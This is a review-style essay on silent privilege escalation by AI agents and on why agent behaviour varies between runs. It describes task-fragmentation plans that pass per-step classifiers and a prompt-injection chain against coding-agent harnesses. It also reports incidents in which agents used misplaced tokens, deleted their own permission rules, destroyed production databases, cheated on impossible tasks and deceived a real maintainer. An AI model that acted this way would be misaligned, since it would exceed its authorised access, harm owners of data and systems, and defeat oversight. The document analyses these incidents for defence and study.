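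| Quasi-identifier aggregation | It joins harmless staff fields into a set that identifies individuals | 2 of 3 |

Ten of the 14 plans (71%) counted as violations. In their abstract, Ahad and colleagues present this as the share of "enterprise requests" that produce such plans, but a model wrote these requests to cause violations, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests lead to them. When the researchers wrote the requests themselves, the rate was 44%. With a smaller orchestrator, Llama 3.1 8B, it was 36%, partly because that model failed to produce any plan for five of the requests. Ahad and colleagues conclude that better planners make the attack more effective. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from only two models.

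For a plan to count, every subtask had to pass the classifiers. They expressed this condition as a fragmentation score,

`FS(P) = 1 − max_i max_c f_c(T_i)`

where f_c(T_i) is the risk that classifier c assigns to subtask T_i. The score is 1 if no classifier finds any risk in any subtask. All fourteen plans scored 1, but only two classifiers, both content-moderation models, entered the calculation. The abstract's claim that every subtask passed six families of classifier conflicts with the paper's own results. A third and a fourth family also flagged nothing. A fifth, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, though it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones and so was of little use. The sixth examined whole plans instead of subtasks, and it flagged all the harmless ones.

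The classifiers' failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Moderation models detect content such as threats and abuse, and a subtask about publishing a sales report contains none. Ahad and colleagues also had a general language model score single subtasks against company policy. In 12 of the 14 scenarios, it gave at least one subtask 4 out of 5, the score that counted as a violation for a whole plan. A checker given the policy could therefore detect much of what the classifiers missed from a single step. The paper also presents a theorem that no improvement in subtask classifiers can close the gap, but it holds only for plans whose subtasks are harmless on their own. By the researchers' own account, none of the 14 scenarios was a pure case of this.

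Checking the whole plan worked better. Before any agent started work, Ahad and colleagues gave another model, Mistral 7B, the full plan and the relevant policy clauses, and asked it to cite the clause that the plan broke. It judged ten plans unsafe and was uncertain about the other four. Its success against "all confirmed attacks" is circular, because a plan counted as confirmed only if this model had called it unsafe. Ahad and colleagues suggest rejecting a plan automatically when the model's confidence exceeds 0.85, but only four of the ten unsafe verdicts passed that threshold, so a person would have had to decide the rest.

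A set of fixed rules gives more independent evidence. The rules trace data through each plan and check for combinations such as a bulk retrieval followed by a transfer to an outside destination. They flagged 12 of the 14 plans and none of the individual subtasks. Neither the rules nor the Mistral model flagged any of eight harmless plans, but with so few plans, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 31% at the 95% confidence level. No agent carried out any of these plans, so the study measures planning and not actual leaks.

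Hossain and colleagues isolated the effect of history more cleanly by testing one monitor with and without its memory of earlier steps. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor caught 69 with that memory and 16 without it. The 80 cases are five scripted variants of each of sixteen attacks, so they amount to fewer than 80 independent trials. Their test is the better support for Chu's claim that judging each call separately misses this kind of escalation.

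### A harmless command and a public reply

Working software has failed in this way. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported on tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security. He attacked coding agents from three vendors, in their default configurations and on the vendors' own repositories. When someone proposes a code change, agents of this kind automatically read the description, which an outsider may have written, run commands to examine the problem and post a reply in a public thread.

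In Anthropic's pipeline, the harness approved a command because it looked safe and published the output by default. A command that only reads data is usually harmless, and so is a public reply to a public report. Together they let an outsider recover the pipeline's secrets. Anthropic patched each flaw and paid Meged for it, and he told Help Net Security that he learned from every patch where to look next. By the last round he was getting secrets out without writing anything or connecting to an outside machine.

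Prompt injection started the chain, but Meged attributes the flaw to the harness, which labelled the command safe at one stage and didn't recheck that label when the output went somewhere public. He recommends repeating the check when the next stage uses the result. The intended scope is clear in this case, because no company means to publish its own secrets.

The other two findings do not fit this pattern. Google's tool did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. This was classical privilege escalation, because an access check failed. In OpenAI's tool, a later stage of a job trusted material that an earlier stage could leave in a shared workspace, much as in the Cline attack. The account is Meged's own, and he builds automated attack-testing agents for a living. It shows that these chains exist in widely used products, but he does not say how many attempts they took.

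### Is this escalation, or a missing rule?

A sceptic could say that the company with one lawyer forgot a rule. If the payroll system had blocked averages for very small groups, the second call would have failed, preventing the forbidden result. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' access rules, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

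In other cases somebody had written the rule. Hossain and colleagues' user had asked for totals only. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the check on single purchases, and the day's total is $270. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of recent losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, nothing repeats the check, and the account gets an automatic quote. (The examples are invented, and three of the four authors work for a vendor, RunCtrl.)

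A sceptic would be right to say that the purchasing system needs a running total and the insurer needs a second check. With both repairs, whether a step is allowed depends on more than that step. The failure came from the company applying its rules to single steps, and more rules of that kind would not have helped.

Kurady and colleagues' most ambitious example is less convincing. An insurance pipeline must send any case with three or more material exceptions to a person. The first step finds four. Later steps merge two addresses that turn out to be one property, match a loss to a claim already on file, and judge a discrepancy in floor area too small to matter. One exception remains, so the case never goes to a person. Kurady and colleagues call this authority creep, because the steps together made a decision that none of them had the authority to make. But they also say correcting a plain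 error doesn't count, and two of the three removals look like corrections. If those two were right, the case never had more than two material exceptions, and the pipeline followed the policy.

An incomplete policy explains how the gap arose, but the result is also an escalation if somebody gained effective privilege, as happened in the clear cases. The purchasing agent could spend $20 a day more than the company had allowed, and the team leaders learned a figure from a file they were not allowed to read. Nobody had thought through the policy for Hardy's compiler either, and the customer gained enough effective privilege to overwrite the billing records.

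A company also cannot complete its policy by listing every bad combination of tools. An agent with 20 tools has 1,048,555 possible combinations of two or more, not counting differences in order or arguments. A rule that forbids an outcome, such as any individual's pay leaving the payroll system, is shorter. But whoever enforces that rule must recognise that the average pay for the legal department is an individual's pay if the department has only one employee.

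### Who decides what was intended

Ji and colleagues judge escalation by what the user's request requires, and by that standard the salary e-mail was not an escalation. The lawyer would probably disagree, and the head of payroll might too.

The user can also be mistaken about what the company allows. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), an employee asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The human-resources department has temporarily left a planning document there that contains pay guidance and is restricted to its own staff and managers. The request covers everything in the folder, but in this case the restriction should prevail, because human resources set it and the employee didn't know about it.

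Wu and Gong tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 risky requests with every confidentiality label removed from what the model could see. Each model broke the policy on 54 to 59 of the requests. In one type of case, the user has the agent read a document that partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report, and then send an outside partner a summary of both. The failure rates are weak evidence about the models' judgement, since even a careful employee could not have known the rules from the same material. They do show that recording an intention somewhere in the company does not help an agent that cannot see it.

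Written rules leave room for disagreement too. Ahad and colleagues had two models judge the same fourteen plans against company policy. One model judged all fourteen to be violations, and the other judged ten to be. Wu and Gong reviewed 600 runs by hand against a policy they had written themselves and changed 32 of the original labels.

If nobody wrote a rule down, other restrictions can serve as evidence of what the company wanted. The company in the salary example had closed its individual pay records, so it is fair to infer that it did not want an agent to reconstruct one. The inference is harder when the result itself was never restricted. An agent that compares shared calendars with door-entry logs might work out which employee is seeing a doctor every week. The company may have no file containing that fact and therefore no restriction on it. Wu and Gong acknowledge in *Beyond Single-Agent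 Alignment* that their model does not cover rules that exist only in people's heads. In such a case, the company has to ask somebody what it would have wanted, usually after the agent has sent the message, and the manager who requested the message may answer differently from the employee it concerns.

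## Agents that widen their own access to finish a task

An agent can exceed the access people meant it to have even when nobody is attacking it and its user is entitled to everything involved. This happens when the agent meets an obstacle and uses something within reach to get past it. It may pick up a credential nobody issued to it, loosen the settings that restrict it, or use a right it does have, such as deleting files, where nobody wanted it used. Anthropic's own staff have seen agents do this, although Ji and colleagues assumed that agents exceed their privileges only when an adversary prompts them to.

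### Credentials left within reach

A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a new model's tests and known faults. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked the model to open a pull request (a proposed change to code) on GitHub. The model was not logged in. It could have asked the user to log in, but instead it searched an internal system, found an access token that someone had misplaced there, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different person. GitHub would then have evaluated something like

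`check(owner of the token, open pull request, repository) → true`

The answer is correct because the token's owner was allowed to open pull requests. But the owner had not asked for anything, and GitHub's records would presumably show the change under the owner's name.

In another case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask a bot its question in a public channel from its user's account. The user could have asked the bot the same thing, so no human gained any access, but the agent gained the ability to post under a person's name. This case is less clear than the GitHub one. Anthropic notes that the agent had intentionally broad permissions on that computer, and the lack of a search tool doesn't prove that anybody had decided to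 withhold one.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the model searched for credentials and tried to get round their sandbox (the isolated environment they ran in) and raise their own permissions. Trying to get round a sandbox is closer to an ordinary break-in than picking up a stray token is. In several cases these versions reached resources that Anthropic had intentionally kept from them, including credentials for messaging services and source control.

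Anthropic gives no rate for the token incidents with Opus 4.6. It collected hundreds of observations from internal users and had an older model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in the company's everyday coding work. That check found occasional incidents of the same kind, including some in which the model switched to overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed.

In each of these cases, the agent hit an obstacle before it overreached. A person whose request is refused often gives up or asks someone. In an agent's loop, the model runs again with the refusal in its context and the task unfinished, so its next action may well be an attempt to reach the goal another way.

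### Settings that the agent can edit

In *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, Bosch (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to prepare changes to two open-source projects. He had blocked web access and the command that uploads code so that he could review everything before it left his machine. When the changes were ready, the agent told him to approve the upload at a prompt, but no prompt appeared because the rule blocked the command outright. Bosch replied that he needed to know how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now". The agent deleted the two rules against uploading, uploaded both changes, and offered to restore the old settings.

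Bosch says his message could be read as either a question or an order. Many readers would take it as an order, and he was entitled to give one, so the episode is weak evidence that agents override their users. His complaint about the uploads is stronger. The agent said that removing the rules would bring the approval prompts back, but then it ran the uploads immediately instead of stopping to let him review them.

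Where the rules are stored matters more than how the message is worded. Claude Code kept them in a settings file on Bosch's computer, and the agent could change that file with the same tool it used to edit source code. Bosch had also had the agent write the rules in the first place. Rules stored this way restrain an agent only as long as it doesn't change the file. Bosch cites two earlier reports of the same weakness, from November 2025 and January 2026, by people who were deliberately testing the permission system. One of them had made the file read-only and assigned it to the administrator account, but Bosch says neither measure worked. All of this comes from one user, Bosch, who runs a lab that studies how language models handle constraints.

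The escalation was only partly silent, because the rule blocked the upload at first and the agent said in the conversation what it was doing. But nothing checked the decisive step, the edit to the settings file. That edit expanded Claude Code's own permissions, whereas John's nominal permissions never changed. A later upload would therefore pass every check until someone restored the rules.

### Destruction within the agent's rights

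An agent can do serious damage without gaining any new access. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten of eleven jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of his files, and the old copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk, in this case his live files. The agent followed them while clearing out the old copy and deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes. About 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored history from which he might have recovered them. The story comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared.

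Strictly speaking, the agent gained no privilege here, because it could already delete the developer's files before the job started. The deletion exceeded only what he had clearly said he wanted. It still counts as escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition, because the request did not require it. It also belongs with the token incidents because the operating system had no basis for blocking it.

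A Russian security site published a similar report in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

At PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. It found a token for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the company's data, and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the event to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the volume.

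Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reported that the company had recovered all the data. The deletion had hidden the backups from the customer's view but had not erased them. He also explained that a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same request directly deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both. This protects the data, although a customer's service may still go down until someone notices and reverses the deletion.

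Abdelwahab added that the token covered the customer's whole account, even though a narrower type was available. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* casts doubt on how much the narrower type would have helped. Railway's most limited token still allowed any action within one environment, so a token for changing the live system's web-address settings could also delete its data. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if the token was meant for work on the live system, as The Daily WTF suggests, that restriction would have made it useless for that work.

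Much of the attention went to the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken, which it produced when Crane's team asked it to explain itself. The list is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because the model wrote it from a conversation that already included the deletion and the question. It does suggest that the model could connect the action with the rules once asked, which makes it more plausible that a required pause before the deletion would have helped.

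### What a request leaves unsaid

*When Convenience Becomes Risk* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason an agent takes a drastic step when milder ones are available is that the user's request leaves out details. The paper studies agents that use the command line, change files or adjust network settings on the computer they run on. People usually tell such an agent what result they want, but seldom say whether it may use administrator rights, install software for the whole machine, or make changes that last beyond the current session. Lu and colleagues call this semantic under-specification. The agent has to fill in the missing details before it can act, and may do so differently from how the user would have.

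They call the dangerous result a "security-divergent plan". They don't use symbols, but the definition amounts to

`plan ∈ Achieves(goal)   but   plan ∉ Respects(unstated limits)`

Many plans can achieve one goal. The limits that the user left out appear nowhere in the text the model receives, so the model can only supply them from its training or infer them from the situation. Lu and colleagues illustrate the range of plans with three requests:

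| Request | A contained plan | A broader plan that also reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Get a project running on the user's machine | Install what it needs inside the project's own folder, and ask before changing anything else | Install packages for the whole system, change start-up files and turn off checks that get in the way |
| Make an app accessible to collaborators | Set up a temporary link that requires a login | Open the firewall, turn off the login and leave a public address running |
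| Stop a deployment from crashing | Read the logs and undo the one faulty setting | Delete stored data, overwrite settings and loosen file permissions |

The request in each row is the same, but the broader plan needs more privilege, lasts longer or exposes more. Lu and colleagues point out that filtering particular commands may not help much, because an agent that cannot use one command may reach the same result with another.

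The researchers tested the idea on OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline intruder had installed on users' machines, mostly by asking it for plans without letting it carry them out. When they asked it to make an app accessible to collaborators, repeated runs produced plans for shared hosting, encrypted connections and user accounts. That is a larger project than the user had asked for, although encryption and accounts are protections. When they gave it a repair task in a named project folder, the plans tended to stay inside that folder. When they named the same folder but asked it to give collaborators access, the plans grew again to include publishing the code. Naming a specific folder narrowed the plans only when the goal didn't encourage the agent to go beyond it.

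Lu and colleagues tested only one agent and give no rates, and the plans they report were milder than the worst in their examples. But their explanation fits the GitHub case. The user who asked the agent to "make a pull request" didn't specify whose token to use, and would probably have thought it absurd to have to.

Unclear limits explain other cases poorly. The developer who lost 48,000 files had told the agent to leave the originals alone. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her mailbox after it had behaved well on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her orders to stop. Anthropic recorded a case in which Opus 4.6 misused an internal tool in a way that required a setting with an explicit prohibition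 in its name, `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`.

### Nineteen actions in a British test

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior" for when a model reaches its goal by means that nobody wanted. He applied the term to an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

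AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, with seven models, that tested how well agents attack simulated computer networks. Each agent worked without supervision towards a target, such as a protected piece of data. The testers had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are meant to block misuse for hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

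In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents stayed inside their sandbox, as Scientific American also stressed. AISI had given them internet access to fetch tools, but nobody had restricted it to that use, so they could also message strangers.

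The conduct went on from 25 to 28 July before AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert about data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff discovered what the agents had been doing only when they read the records of the runs. They shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

These runs show that current models can deceive real people to complete a task without being told to, but they are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do so. The actions were concentrated in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with none in the 44 runs of the other five models. The runs were not independent trials, so 9 out of 43 can't be treated as a 21% failure rate. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

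The task was also unusual because AISI had asked the agents to attack something, so they had to work out where the permitted attack ended. An agent that files expense claims does not have to do this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It also cannot yet say when they understood that their actions were real. If an agent believed it was still in a simulation, its behaviour would show poor judgement about its surroundings more than a willingness to harm.

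Some features of the test carry over to ordinary use. Like the agents in the test, many deployed agents have internet access. AISI also admits it had no monitoring designed to watch these runs as they happened, and a company that relies on general security alerts is in much the same position.

### A real breach at Hugging Face

In a loosely related incident earlier in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AISI considered its own findings alongside recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, and concluded that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authorised scope in a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models.

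The Hugging Face incident was a breach in the ordinary sense, because the agents entered a company's systems without permission, so it falls outside silent escalation. But as in the token cases, the agents were working on a task and exceeded the access people meant them to have for it. Agents that use a colleague's misplaced token may differ from agents that break into another company mainly in skill and opportunity. Alternatively, most models that would use the token may still reliably avoid breaking into another company, though the incident makes this harder to assume.

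### Loose permissions or a persistent model?

People who explain these incidents tend to blame either the access or the model. Madden (2026) takes the first view in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools. He calls such deletions failures of tools, not of agents. Most commenters on the post about the 48,000 files blamed the developer for having no remote backup. The same response could apply to a further case in October 2026, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, which concerned an agent with access to a production server.

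This view has considerable merit. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the volume without the stray token it found on the disk, and Bosch's agent could not have removed its own rules if its settings file had been write-protected. AISI wrote that its own design choices had partly enabled its agents' behavior.

But models with the same access behave differently, which permissions can't explain. Anthropic gave several models tasks that it had made impossible, on simulated desktops where the agent works by clicking and typing. Opus 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to work around the obstacles without asking. When it had to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. When a web page was broken, it often used hidden programming interfaces, although it had been told to use only the page. It was the first of these models to do such things even when its standing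 instructions discouraged them. Models also differed in AISI's runs, where Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the unsanctioned actions, although the comparison is rough because of the faulty prompts and reused accounts.

The PocketOS deletion is further evidence for this view. In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 using misplaced tokens, and in April the same model used one at PocketOS while running in another company's harness. Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

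The disposition seems to be a strong tendency to keep going, with too little weight on whose property the models use along the way, rather than a hidden agenda. Anthropic had another of its models review several hundred thousand records from the training of Opus 4.6. It found no clear deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. AISI likewise concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete the task.

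From one model to the next, this tendency can increase in some situations and decrease in others. On the same simulated desktops, Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take the most blatant shortcuts, such as grabbing credentials to get past a login. In ordinary coding tests, it was more careful about destructive commands. Instructions also help, but only partly. On a set of impossible coding problems, Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of cases with minimal instructions and in 23% when the prompt told it to report that a task was impossible instead.

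Developers can also change the tendency through training. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives that model's rate of destructive actions as 0.8%, compared with 25% two generations earlier. If that is right, most of the destructive behavior on that test disappeared without anyone removing a permission. In *Claude Fable 5*, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in use to serve a user's goals. On 24 July, six days before Antipov's story about the destroyed database, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. By September, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

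Companies' admissions against their own interest deserve the most weight, and here they implicate both the model and the access it was given. Anthropic, which sells the model, wrote that Opus 4.6 had "acted irresponsibly" in acquiring tokens. Abdelwahab, whose company, Railway, issued the PocketOS token, conceded that its process had steered customers towards more access than they needed, though he also blamed the agent for treating deletion as a reasonable step. Both causes were necessary in that case, because either a more cautious model or a token without the right to delete would have prevented the deletion.

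A company that uses agents can change their permissions itself. It can't retrain the model, and instructions reduce overreach without ending it. But it can't remove every dangerous right, because some tasks need them. The agent that deleted the 48,000 files needed permission to delete, since about 7,300 files were supposed to go. It doesn't appear to have disregarded its orders. It misunderstood what a junction was, and a person with the same rights and misunderstanding could have deleted the same files. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have saved them in either case.

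## What makes an agent's behaviour vary from run to run

Goel's agent used a command shell in only four of ten runs of the same task. Engineers call such variation non-determinism, but it has at least four different causes. The software that runs a model chooses the model's words partly at random. The computers running that software round their calculations differently at different times. The agent's surroundings change between runs, and so does the model whenever its provider updates it. A model can also respond differently to two requests that a person would consider the same.

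Strictly speaking, only the random picking and the rounding count as non-determinism, because a changed web page or a reworded request changes the agent's input. But a company that removes one kind of variation can easily believe the others are gone too.

### Random choice

A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

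`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

The developer sets the temperature T, and a higher value makes low-scoring tokens more likely. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent choosing among four actions, each treated as a single token for simplicity.

| Action | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
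| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would deny the request in about 19 out of 1,000 runs, even though the model scored denial far below every other option. At a temperature of 0.5, it would deny the request in about 1 out of 1,000 runs.

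The software chooses each token using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A developer can therefore repeat a run exactly by fixing the seed and keeping everything else about the computation the same. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, so the software always takes the token with the highest score.

### Rounding at temperature zero

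An agent's text varies from run to run even at temperature zero, where in principle it should be the same every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that developers often rely on getting the same text, for example when they rerun old tests after changing a program.

The explanation starts with how computers add. They store these numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme case:

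`(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0   but   0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1`

On the first line of arithmetic, 0.1 is too small to register next to the huge number and vanishes.

A server that runs a language model handles many users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can compute a whole sum alone. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then add up the parts, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. An identical batch gives identical numbers. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which engineers had often blamed for the variation, does not affect the numbers when a model is writing text.

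The differences are tiny and change the text only when two tokens have almost the same score, but that happens often enough to notice. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

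The repair slows inference. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode since added to a widely used server program. A company that runs its own model can switch this mode on, but one that rents a model usually has to accept what the provider offers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found that repeated answers diverged rarely and at few token positions.

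### A changed world and a changed wording

Fixing the random seed does not prevent the web pages and files an agent reads from changing between runs. If the finance department rewrites the expense policy on the shared drive, an agent that files claims will read the new text next week and may act differently, as it should. Hydari and Iqbal list databases, clocks, timeouts and human replies among the other things that can differ between two runs of the same request.

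The model can change too. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, warn that a provider may silently replace a model with a new version under the same name. OpenAI attaches a fingerprint to its replies so that customers can notice changes to its systems. A model with the same published weights can also perform differently at two providers if they use different prompt templates or compress it differently.

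Of the causes of variation, sensitivity to wording is the least random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent may handle one phrasing correctly every time and the other wrongly every time. The paper calls this a lack of robustness and measures it separately from consistency, which concerns repeated runs of the same request. The same weakness can appear when a database returns its columns in a different order.

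### How one early difference spreads

Small differences in wording can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because some of an agent's words are commands. A chatbot does no harm by writing "New York City" instead of "Queens". In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, an agent writes a database query that might select only customers whose status is "active", or might also include those who are "pending", so a difference of a few tokens changes whose records it retrieves.

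A different query returns a different result, which influences every later action because the harness adds it to the model's context. Differences also carry forward within each reply, because the model generates each token based on the ones it has already generated.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) twice asked an agent based on Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, to improve the part of the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely and solved the task.

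Bjarnason and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often a change of phrase decides the outcome. Many differences have no lasting effect, because the runs reach the same result by different routes. But Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) also report in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that the variation compounds over time. They measured how far two runs from the same starting state drift apart in meaning, then trained models to keep that drift small. This training made scores less variable in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark they tried, so the tendency can be changed.

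### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

The Django pair came from one of the largest studies of this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests that check each repair. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

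The share of problems solved was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher in the best of the ten runs than in the worst. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between two runs, from the 5th token to the 56th in the median case for one model, but the final scores varied at least as much as before. Rounding may not account for all of this variation, because the agents ran real commands whose timing and results could also differ.

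A few points may sound minor, but the total hides most of the variation. Take DeepSWE, a model trained for coding, in one of the two harnesses. It solved 34.4% of problems on average, and its ten totals stayed within 5.4 points of each other. With five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. The difference between those figures means that for 37.4% of the problems, a typical set of five attempts contained both a success and a failure. The successes and failures largely cancelled out in the total. (The paper's introduction puts the largest gap between best and worst case at 24.9 points, which its own figures for this agent exceed.)

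*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated a full test of tool-using agents three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a memory test six times at temperature zero, and the totals stayed within 0.84 points. These results suggest that such tests can rank systems fairly, but they don't show whether a particular task will turn out the same way on each run.

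Newer models still vary from run to run. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) gave agents 18 tasks that involved working out and rebuilding an electronic circuit, and ran each task twice. The two scores for the same task differed by an average of 15.4 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. With guidance about the circuit's function, the average gaps fell to 11.0 and 7.1 points. Eighteen tasks are too few to compare the two models, but the gaps are large for both.

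### Hard questions and unsteady agents

If an agent succeeds half the time, it may be solving the easy half of its tasks reliably, or it may be solving every task on half its attempts. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate these cases with the intraclass correlation coefficient, a statistic that medical researchers use to judge how repeatable a measurement is:

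`ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)`

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions, which is high when some questions are much harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance within questions, which is high when repeated attempts at the same question give different results. An ICC of 1 means the outcome depends only on the question.

Most agents ran 64 times on each question from two tests, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions require research and calculation with tools, at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. The table shows results for two models with web search. The variance within questions is calculated from the two published figures beside it.

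| Test and model | Correct answers | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.304 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.06 | 0.735 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.09 | 0.496 |

On GAIA, GPT-5's repeated attempts at the same question disagreed about twice as much as GPT-4o's, even though its ICC was double. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these results that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. GPT-4o's attempts at each question varied little because it got nearly everything wrong every time, and its ICC was low because it did about equally badly on every question. A company that wants to know whether its agent will behave the same way each time should therefore look at the variance within questions as well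 as the ICC.

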